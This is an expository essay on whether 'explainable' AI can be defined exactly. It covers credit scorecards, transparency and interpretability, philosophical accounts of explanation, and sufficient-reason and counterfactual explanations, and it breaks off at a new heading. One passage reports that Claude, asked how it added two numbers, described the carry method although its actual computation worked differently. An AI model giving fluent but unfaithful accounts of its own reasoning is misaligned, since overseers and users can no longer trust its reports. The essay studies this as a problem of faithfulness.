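# Can "explainable" be defined precisely enough to build into AI, and how much understanding is enough?

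## What does it mean to build "explainable" into code?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science that aims to explain AI systems, or their individual decisions, in terms people can understand. The name dates from about 2016, but the aim is older. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Worry about bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring raised public interest in the 2010s, and lawmakers and standards bodies now ask for systems that are explainable, interpretable or transparent. A computer can enforce such a requirement only if somebody states it exactly. This is difficult for "explainable" because the word describes what a person can do with a system, and the person is not part of the code.

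### Rules that people write and rules that come out of data

A conventional program for approving loans is a list of instructions. For example, it might refuse applicants who missed a payment in the past year and check the income of the rest. An engineer chose each line and can usually give a reason for it.

In machine learning, the engineer instead specifies three things, which *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) lists as an objective, a model to be trained and an optimisation technique. The objective is a number to minimise or maximise, such as the share of past loans that the model misjudges. The model starts as a formula with blanks in it, and the optimisation technique fills the blanks with the values that best meet the objective on the past records. *Learning by Design* (2021) distinguishes the "learner", a program that a person writes, from the model that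 the learner produces. The engineer shapes the model's behaviour only by designing the learner. So the source code has no line that states the rule for refusing a loan, where a programmer could add a requirement to give reasons.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) grades systems from 0 to 4 by how much the data determine. At Level 0, people fix the whole rule. At Level 1, people fix the shape of the formula and the data determine its numbers, as in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. At Level 2, the data also determine which options are used from a list people wrote, such as which facts about an applicant to include. At Level 3, the data determine the structure itself, as when an algorithm builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Neural networks are at Level 4, because the data determine even the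 intermediate quantities the model computes.

A high level does not by itself make a model hard to read. Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. People chose the features (input factors, such as income) and the cut-off points between bands for one card, which made it Level 1. Algorithms chose both for the other, which made it Level 3. The finished cards have the same format and perform almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated card ranks the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the manual card does so 85.0% of the time.

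### A scorecard and a neural network

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained a still smaller card on the same dataset. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, and this is the whole of its points table:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
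| Share of revolving credit limit in use (capped at 1.5, rounded to one decimal) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 |
| Any previous delinquency | +9 |

A second table converts the total into a risk: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% at 25. Suppose a 40-year-old borrower uses 60% of her credit limit, has nine open credit lines and no mortgage, and once paid more than a month late. She scores 6 + 1 + 9 = 16, a risk of 26.8%. A lender who reviews anyone above 10% will flag her. If she cleared her balance, she would still have 10 points, a risk of 14.0%, and would still be flagged. If she also closed two credit lines, she would have 9 points and her risk would drop to 2.8%. She can work this out by hand. She can also object to it, because it is hard to believe that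 closing two credit lines would cut anyone's risk by 80%.

Courts and hospitals already use cards like this. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes two of them, the PSA in criminal justice and APACHE II, which adds up points for abnormal physiological readings, age and chronic illness.

A neural network could do the lender's job too. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Large language models have billions of weights. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) starts from the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size. In one sense, then, nothing about a neural network is mysterious, because someone who has every weight has the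 complete rule and could calculate any output by hand, given enough time.

She does not know what the numbers mean. The 9 on the scorecard is for "any previous delinquency", but a weight in the middle of a network applies to a quantity that arose in training and that nobody named, and its effect depends on a great many other weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that in ordinary networks each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do several jobs at once. OpenAI's researchers write there that they "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that their systems have learned. Working out these mechanisms takes a lot of effort even for people with full access.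 In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers who had every weight of the company's own model needed a few hours to make sense of how it processed a prompt of some tens of words, and they recovered only a fraction of the computation.

### The vocabulary

Access to the weights is a matter of *transparency*, which means that information about a system, such as its data, design, code or rules, is available, whether or not anyone understands it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. These problems need different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because the company does not publish the formula, and publishing it might well be enough to let outsiders follow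 it. Publishing a language model's weights does little to help anyone understand the model, because it is too complicated.

An *interpretable model*, such as the five-line card, is simple or structured enough for people to follow directly, without a second tool to explain it. *Explainable* is the broader term, and means that someone can get an account of the system or its decision that they can understand, by any means. Usage varies, partly because people disagree about the concept itself. Gambhir and colleagues, for example, reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to scientific knowledge. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) found no definition that applies universally.

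When a model is not interpretable, it needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which comes from a separate method applied after training. Often this is a stand-in, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes *global* stand-ins, which approximate the original model over the whole training set and so explain the model, from *local* ones, which approximate it only in some neighbourhood of a single input and explain one decision. The distinction hardly matters for the scorecard, because the table is the global explanation and every local explanation (6 + 1 + 9) follows from it. It matters a lot for a network, because a local stand-in fitted around one borrower isn't guaranteed to hold for the next, and it depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chose.

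Rudin and colleagues think post-hoc explanation is a poor substitute for an interpretable model when the stakes are high, and they illustrate this with estate agents. One agent names a price and gives no reason. Another says the price came from the roof and the back yard but doesn't say how, like the popular "saliency maps" that highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They would trust a third agent, who goes through comparable houses and shows the calculation. They also argue that a model built to explain another must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, one could use it instead of the original. That is right, but the explanation may still be correct about the case at hand, and this can sometimes be tested. An interpretable form also doesn't guarantee that the reader will understand the model. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial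 Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an extremely large decision tree, which an expert could in principle follow branch by branch but a lay person may find impenetrable.

### Four places where a requirement can enter

A demand for explainability can act on the training of a model, on the finished model, or on each use of it. Rudin and colleagues write the training problem in a form that has room for two different demands:

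minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model, the zᵢ are the n training examples, and the loss measures how badly f does on each.

**A limit on which models may be learned.** This is the constraint at the end of the formula. Chi and Birbil allowed only whole-number points from −10 to 10. With eight features to choose from, their training program can return only about 38 billion possible points tables. OpenAI's researchers limited a language model in a comparable way by forcing the great majority of its weights to be zero. The limit has to be on a property that a machine can test, such as the number of features, the range of the points or the depth of a tree. The training program enforces the limit as it searches, and anyone with the finished model can check it by counting. The weakness is that the property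 is only a measurable stand-in for human understanding, and at this stage nobody has shown the model to a person.

**A term in the training objective.** The penalty in the formula makes training accept extra complexity only if it reduces the loss enough. Suppose the loss is the share of cases misjudged, the penalty is the number of leaves (end points) of a decision tree, and the penalty's weight, C, is 0.01. Training then adds a leaf only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point. Both the complexity measure and C must be exact. An inspector with the finished tree can count its leaves but cannot work out C from them, so she also needs the training settings. The penalty doesn't guarantee a simple tree, because training will choose one with forty leaves if they reduce the error enough. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution to their formula need not be interpretable enough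 to use. Chi and Birbil's formula has a penalty on the number of features. In the credit example they set it to zero, and the search still gave no points to three of the eight features, so the penalty is not the reason that card is short.

**A check before release.** Explainability can also be a requirement that a model must meet before release, with no change to its training. The check can include things that no training formula contains, such as a trial in which loan officers try to predict what the model will do. To be exact, it needs a test, a set of cases and a pass mark, as well as examiners who did not build the model. US banking has a pre-release check and independent examiners. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, says banks should generally validate a model before first use and have it challenged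 by experts who are independent and influential enough to force changes. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model is sound, but does not define them or set a pass mark. The guidance does not cover generative AI, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

The law can require an account of individual decisions, as Article 86 of the EU AI Act does for decisions that rest on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights may obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. On Poretschkin's reading, it is unsettled whether the simplest scorecards count as AI under the Act. A law that creates such a duty must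 specify who owes the account, who may ask for it and what it must contain. The person who receives the account checks it first, and a regulator or court may later review it case by case.

That first check is weak because a reader can find a false account perfectly clear. Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That answer lacks *faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A duty to explain that does not mention faithfulness can be met with an explanation that is fluent but false.

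### What the condition is, and how much of it is enough

Writing any of these requirements takes two decisions that people often confuse. The first is which condition to measure, such as the number of features or the share of the computation that an explanation covers. The second is the threshold at which a system has enough of it. A bank could decide to count features and still have to argue over whether to stop at five or fifty. People can also have a threshold in mind before they have settled the condition. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an explanation, drawn from some of a model's parameters, that accounts for 70% of what happens to the input on its way to the output. People would have to agree on what the 70% measures before they could argue about whether it is enough. The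 paper also points out that even a sound explanation may be too complex for its audience.

Even deciding what an explanation must include is difficult. Suppose the law entitles the borrower with 16 points to know the main elements of the decision. The 9 points for her late payment surely count, and the 6 for her balance probably do. The single point for her credit lines is the smallest item on the card, but if she pays off her balance, that point keeps her above the lender's cutoff.

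## Why has "explainable" no agreed meaning?

People who work on explainability do not agree about what the word covers. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities. Seven of them treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Ten said that explainability is about why a model gave a particular output, and ten said that interpretability is about the model's internals. Among those interviewed, the researchers' definitions varied more than the practitioners' did. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that the literature often uses interchangeably, including "transparency", "justification", "insight" and "cause".

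A glossary would only partly settle what "explainable" means, because the word is ambiguous, vague, relative to an audience and open to cases nobody has foreseen. A definition deals with each of these problems differently.

### What a definition can cure

The word "interpretable" is ambiguous because Rudin and colleagues use it for a property of models, whereas Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses it for a property of explanations. A lender ordered to be "interpretable" might have to replace its model under Rudin's meaning, but might only have to write clearer letters under Zerilli's. The drafter of a document can remove the ambiguity completely by stipulating what the word means, but only within that document.

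A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Sokol and Flach place understanding on a continuous spectrum and illustrate it with decision trees of different sizes. Most people can follow a tree with four leaves and nobody can follow one with four thousand, but no single leaf makes a tree too big to follow. A drafter can fix this too, by setting a limit such as twenty leaves. The exact number will be arbitrary, since no reader would notice a twenty-first leaf, but people accept speed limits that are arbitrary in the same way.

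Explainability also depends on the audience and the purpose. The five-line credit card in the previous section is clear to a loan officer but may mean nothing to an applicant who has never heard of revolving credit. Sokol and Flach accordingly define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a selected group of people, given what they already know and the context. A stipulated definition can name the audience and the task, but it can't remove the dependence on them. "Explainable" then means something different for each audience and task, so two systems that both qualify may have passed quite different tests.

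The remaining problem is open texture, a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), however tightly we think we have defined an expression, there are always possible cases, perhaps remote ones, with no right answer to whether it applies. Waismann imagined an animal that looks and purrs like a cat and later grows to a gigantic size. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law*. People who ban vehicles from a park have not decided what to do about an electric toy car if they never thought of one. Waismann described open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for it. The two do differ in practice, because a drafter can remove vagueness by choosing a number, which she can't do for something she has not thought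 of.

Suppose that in 2015 a regulator had defined an explainable credit model as one whose owner can list the input factors and say how much each one affected the decision. Ten years later, a lender buys a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a paragraph of reasons. The model has no fixed list of factors, and the regulator never considered written reasons, so the definition does not settle whether the paragraph counts as an explanation.

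The regulator could have avoided this gap with a purely mathematical condition, such as "at most five inputs". Waismann's argument was about empirical terms, and a count of inputs always has a definite answer. But the condition can still give a bad result in a case nobody foresaw. A card with five lines passes even if one of them is "score from the neural network". No stipulation can rule out such results, so an exact definition of "explainable" needs somebody with the authority to revise it.

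### Lipton's several ideas

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined and that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He based this on what people want when they ask for interpretability and on the model properties that are supposed to provide it.

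Engineers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that this score leaves out. Lipton identified five such goals: trust, clues about causes, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Even "trust" has more than one meaning. It can mean confidence that the model is accurate, in which case a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpretation. It can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

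One of his examples, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, which was correct in the hospital records because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less care and the prediction would stop being true. The model is therefore fine for someone who wants accurate predictions under the existing treatment, but it has a serious flaw for someone who wants to use it for triage.

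The properties that people call "explainable" are just as varied. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, not just having access to information about it, and he describes three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations differ from all three because they can tell people something useful about a prediction without showing how the model works.

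A system can have one of these properties without another. A scorecard with five thousand plainly worded lines is decomposable, but nobody could hold it in mind. A person can calculate a weighted sum of five anonymous variables by hand in a minute without knowing what any of the variables means. Human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency, since they can't inspect the workings of their own brains, but they can give reasons afterwards. So a person who says that human decision-makers are interpretable and neural networks are not may be using the word in two senses.

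Lipton disputed the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature and deep networks are not. A linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The individual weights of a linear model are also harder to interpret than they seem. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

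His own definitions are not exact enough to program. He admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but adds that people might disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude, given the limits of human cognition. That is still a wide range for anyone writing a rule, since a calculation of ten seconds and one of nearly three hours are three orders of magnitude apart.

### Krishnan's case against the concept

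Maya Krishnan thinks that if "explainable" covers several ideas, it is a mistake to pick one and define it. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that nobody is in a position to choose well, and that the choice is often unnecessary.

Krishnan begins by observing that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. An interpretable system is usually defined as one that people can understand, but this leaves open what they must understand about it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, says it might be the prediction, the internal process that produced it, or the justification for it. An explanation of the process doesn't necessarily give the justification. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

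She concludes that we have no way to judge formal definitions of interpretability. Suppose a computer scientist proposes that a model is interpretable if and only if it uses at most ten features. We would test this proposal by comparing it with what "interpretable" means. Since we have no adequate account of that meaning, nobody can tell whether the technical property captures the concept or only shares its name. More mathematics would not help, because the missing account is not mathematical.

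Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often pursue those goals directly. A regulator worried that a lender discriminates can compare refusal and default rates across groups without knowing how the model works. A regulator who demands an interpretable model instead mistakes one possible solution for the problem and rules out the others. Krishnan recommends framing the discussion around the goals themselves wherever possible.

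Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *EIS II* with a parable about an image classifier from Google that confuses Black people with gorillas. Alice, an expert on the insides of neural networks, finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her theory with five kinds of evidence. An edit based on her theory then makes the model label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people are in it.

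Krishnan's proposal is more modest than her title, since she says the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, accept that interpretability serves other goals but think she concludes too quickly from this that it can be left out. They say it might be valuable in itself, but that the value of understanding in science is not enough to establish this. Their better reply is that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. It is sensible to want money even though nearly everything people want it for can be described without mentioning it.

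The pneumonia model supports this reply. Anyone who pursues ends directly has to list them first, and a hospital could have tested its model for accuracy and racial bias without thinking to test how it treated asthma. A doctor who could read the model's rules would see the problem. This is a reason to want general understanding when a system may fail in ways that nobody has listed. Beisbart and Räz also observe that a person affected by a decision usually wants reasons that justify it rather than a scientific explanation, but that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. So justification cannot be pursued entirely without explanation, as Krishnan had hoped it could.

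The comparison with money fails in a way that matters to anyone writing a specification, because explanations have no common unit of value. A pound can buy bread or a train ticket, but an explanation of a credit model that helps an engineer find a bug may be useless to an applicant who wants to appeal. Krishnan's advice therefore works well when the goal is known and can be measured from outside the model, as with refusal rates. Beisbart and Räz give a good reason to keep the concept for other cases, but not a way to measure it.

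### Separating explanation from interpretation

Another way to deal with an ambiguous word is to split its meanings between two words. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, claim that neural networks of any size are already explainable, but that people lack an explanation they can understand.

Erasmus and colleagues rely on four established accounts of scientific explanation. In the oldest, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and particular facts. For example, the law that magnets attract iron-bearing metals, together with the fact that somebody moved a magnet near a steel ball, explains why the ball rolled. If we replace the law with ten more detailed ones and add measurements of friction, the explanation becomes harder to follow, but it is still an explanation because it is still a deduction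 from laws and facts. They argue that under the statistical and mechanistic accounts, too, added complexity can make an explanation worse but can't stop it from being an explanation.

They apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. In clinical use, its classifications matched those of experts in 90% of cases across four categories. A Hempel-style explanation of one classification lists every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these. Hardly anyone would understand this explanation, because understanding depends on a person's limits as well as on the explanation.

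On their theory, *interpretation* turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The simple stand-ins described in the previous section count as *approximative* interpretations, because their outputs only approximate the network's. A *local* interpretation, which covers only some of the original cases, can be exact. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs this is the same as f(x) = x, so a person who only cares about positive inputs can use the simpler rule without error. A system is interpretable if somebody can provide an interpretation of this kind. They reply briefly to Krishnan that even if the problems she describes have other solutions, it does not follow that we should give up defining interpretability.

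Beisbart and Räz object that the distinction between "explainable" and "interpretable" is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make systems explainable, which would be odd if every system already were. And researchers trying to make a network interpretable normally start with a network they don't understand, not with an explanation that needs simplifying. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat the two words as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding, drawing on the philosophical literature about it.

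Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and calls the claim that neural networks are scientifically explainable either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever causes produced the output, known or unknown. He thinks it is false if the claim means that somebody can always write down a true account. One of his arguments is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This is mistaken, because anyone who has the model file can read the weights and rerun the calculation, even if the training data does not determine them. His stronger point is that Hempel required laws to be general. A list of one network's weights describes only a single artefact. That counts against the deductive version of the claim, and less against the mechanistic versions, which do not depend on laws.

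Even if the proposal is right about the philosophy of explanation, it would let a company comply with a rule requiring "explainable" AI by printing out its model's weights. Erasmus and colleagues would reply, fairly, that such a rule should ask for understandable explanations. But the drafter would then have to define "understandable", which is also vague and depends on the audience.

### Replacing the concept

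Calling a definition "stipulative" is a criticism only if the definition is supposed to report what a word already means. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different aim, *explication*, which he explained in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The new concept replaces the old one for certain purposes. One of his examples was the concept of a fish, which in ordinary speech once included whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one; they did not discover what the word had always meant. The narrower concept lets them say far more that is true of everything it covers.

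Carnap gave four criteria for a good explication, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. The new concept should be similar to the old one, so that it still does what people needed the old one for. It should also be exact and fruitful, though fruitfulness is a matter of degree. If several candidates meet these criteria equally well, the simplest is best. People easily skip the step that comes first, which is to clarify the old concept. It can't be stated exactly, but it should be made "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (Carnap, quoted in De Benedetto 2023).

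A bank might explicate "explainable" by calling a loan model explainable if at least nine in ten newly hired loan officers, given the model and an applicant's file, can work out the applicant's score within five minutes. This is exact once the bank has said how it will choose the officers and files. It is similar to the ordinary idea in the clear cases, because the five-line card would presumably pass and a large neural network would fail. The bank could test whether the explication is fruitful, for example by checking whether officers who can do the calculation also catch more errors. It may well want another explication for applicants, and it doesn't have to claim that this one is what "explainable" really means.

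This greatly weakens Krishnan's point about formal definitions, since an explication doesn't have to match a concept for which we already have an adequate account. Still, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept can amount to changing the subject, and an exact definition of "explainable" could easily do this. The requirement of similarity is meant to prevent it, but similarity is itself inexact and can conflict with fruitfulness, because a more useful concept is often less familiar. By Carnap's standards, Erasmus and colleagues' sense of "explainable" falls short because it applies to every neural network, including those that prompted the complaint. Their classification of interpretations does better, since it names things engineers actually do.

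Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, tried to implement something like Carnap's programme in software. They list five philosophical theories that disagree about what an explanation is, such as a description of a chain of causes and effects or a repair to a fault in somebody's mental picture. They chose Peter Achinstein's theory, which treats explaining as answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. Their program uses language models to estimate how well the text accompanying an AI system answers basic questions (why, how, what for, what if and so on) about each important aspect of the thing to be explained. The average of these estimates is the system's "degree of explainability". In experiments on a healthcare system and a finance system, with more than 190 participants in the user studies, the score rose and fell with explainability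 as they had predicted.

The score is exact, and it may be a good way to find gaps in documentation. But Sovrano and Vitali separate explainability from truth, because they count a false explanation as an explanation. Claude's false story about carrying the one would therefore score well on "how?". That might be acceptable in a theory of explanation, but the score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, which is the main concern in most cases where people demand explainable AI.

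### How often researchers define their terms

Explication helps only if researchers do it, and the best evidence suggests that few do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, that their field has produced methods before deciding what they are for. They searched the abstracts of papers from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. That left 617 papers, which they date to 2023 and 2024, although their breakdown also has a column for ICLR 2025. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. As a check, they ran the same questions on 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing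 one.

| What the paper claims | Three main conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Is mainly mathematical theory | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| Includes a study with human users | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |

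The 11% figure is less reliable than it looks. Moshkovitz and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with their own on 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and agreed on 22 (88%). Since there were 20 questions, probably only one or two of those pairs were about definitions, and the 12% error rate is larger than the 11% itself. Their main text also describes the 11% as papers with any formal definition of an "explainability objective", but they asked Gemini a narrower question, whether a paper gives a mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails. A paper that precisely defined one kind of explanation, without claiming to define the general word, could have counted as a no. We can safely conclude that few papers define the general concept, but we don't know how many define something narrower and useful.

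They also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. Of the 43 respondents, they excluded nine who had used only interpretable models, since most of the questions were about post-hoc methods. About 70% of the remaining 34 were academics. The 34 named 40 different methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, and they mentioned 16 different techniques for it. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Only three gave compliance with regulations as a goal.

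Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, five of them because the explanations matched what they expected. Twenty-six still said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but someone who does not know how to check an explanation is poorly placed to say that it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also too small and too academic to show how common any of this is in industry.

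Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three reasons for not putting definitions first. The first is that the field may be too immature, so theorists would end up polishing methods that don't work. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, not theorems about existing methods. The second is that quick, unrigorous methods may help practitioners sooner. They accept this, but expect neglect of the basics to do more harm in the long run. The third is that agreement might emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where the methods came long before the theory. They think this is unlikely, because deep learning researchers could measure progress by accuracy on shared benchmarks, and explainability has no comparable measure. Engineers could improve image classifiers without a theory by counting errors, but counting errors in explanations requires first deciding what an error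 is, which would already settle most of the definition of "explainable".

Their example of a well-specified goal is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Researchers can define it as the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction, and a computer can search for that change. But an exact definition can still leave out a lot. On the scorecard, the borrower with 16 points would have had 14, and a lower predicted risk, if she had been 52 instead of 40, but she can't change her age.

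## Can the key factors behind one decision be defined exactly?

At least two other kinds of explanation are as exact as the counterfactual one. One picks out facts that guarantee the decision, and the other divides the credit for the decision among the facts. People could call the result of any of the three "the key factors", but the results differ even on a model simple enough to check by hand.

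Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent default (A), and anyone with both high debt (B) and low income (C). It accepts everybody else. An applicant has all three, so the lender refuses her.

### Facts that guarantee the decision

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the applicant that fixes the output whatever her other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, write the guarantee as a formula:

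for every possible profile x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Here v is the applicant's profile, S is the chosen set of features and κ is the model. The set {A} passes, because the lender refuses everyone with a recent default. So does {B, C}. The set {A, B} also guarantees the refusal, but it is not a sufficient reason because B is superfluous. The set {B} fails, because the lender accepts people with high debt if they have a good income and no default.

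*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses this definition to define other terms. The *complete reason* for the refusal combines all the sufficient reasons, so here it is "A, or both B and C". A fact is *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason, and here none does. The paper allows the word "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, so this lender could not say that it refused the applicant because of her default. It could say that the refusal would stand even if she had not defaulted, because she has high debt and low income. This rule is stricter than ordinary speech, but it matters to the applicant. If the letter mentioned only the default, she might wait for it to drop off her record, apply again and get a second refusal.

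Sufficient reasons can also reveal a bias that did not affect the decision. Suppose A were the applicant's ethnic origin. Her refusal wouldn't depend on it, since the lender would refuse her anyway for her debt and income. But {A} would still be a sufficient reason, which means the lender would refuse everyone of that origin.

The formula needs care with features that have more than two values. If the model uses exact incomes, a sufficient reason might contain "income of £18,000", from which the applicant couldn't learn whether £19,000 would lead to the same decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a more general kind of reason that can contain a range of values. Somebody also has to decide which profiles count as possible. If everyone with high debt also had a low income, high debt alone would guarantee a refusal among real people, but it would fail the formula if x ranged over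 every combination of values, including those no real person has.

### The smallest change that would reverse it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people which different values would have produced a different result. The person needs no understanding of the model's internal logic to use this, and the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that such information might satisfy a legal duty to explain. They find a counterfactual by solving

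minimise over x′, while increasing λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ is an altered profile, f is the model and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises altered profiles that do not produce that output, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, is the distance between the two profiles.

No single change would reverse the decision for our applicant. Without the default, she would still have high debt and a low income, and lowering her debt or raising her income would still leave the default. She would need to have no default and either lower debt or a higher income. If distance is the number of facts changed, the closest cases with a different decision are therefore two changes away.

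This follows from the sufficient reasons. To reverse a decision, one has to change at least one fact in every set that guarantees it, which here means changing A and at least one of B and C. Marques-Silva and Huang describe the general result that a program with all the minimal reversals can derive all the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A lender that sends the applicant only one counterfactual tells her much less than the full set would.

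The choice of distance can decide which one she gets. Suppose she could meet the lender's limits by reducing her debt by £3,000 or by earning £4,000 more. Measured in pounds, reducing the debt is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

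If this deviation is £2,000 for debt and £8,000 for income, the debt change scores 1.5 and the income change scores 0.5, so the program now recommends a higher income. Neither measure reflects whether she could get a raise. The formula also fails for a yes/no feature on which most people are alike. If more than half of applicants have no default, the median deviation is zero, and the program has to divide by zero. Wachter and colleagues present the distance as a sensible first choice to refine for each task and recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

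A counterfactual profile can be close to the original and still be impossible. Researchers can make an image classifier change its label by making barely noticeable changes to the pixels. Finding such changes is essentially the same mathematical problem as finding a counterfactual, but a person can't act on the result.

Counterfactuals can still be good evidence of what a model uses. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that race affected those predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

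### Each fact's share

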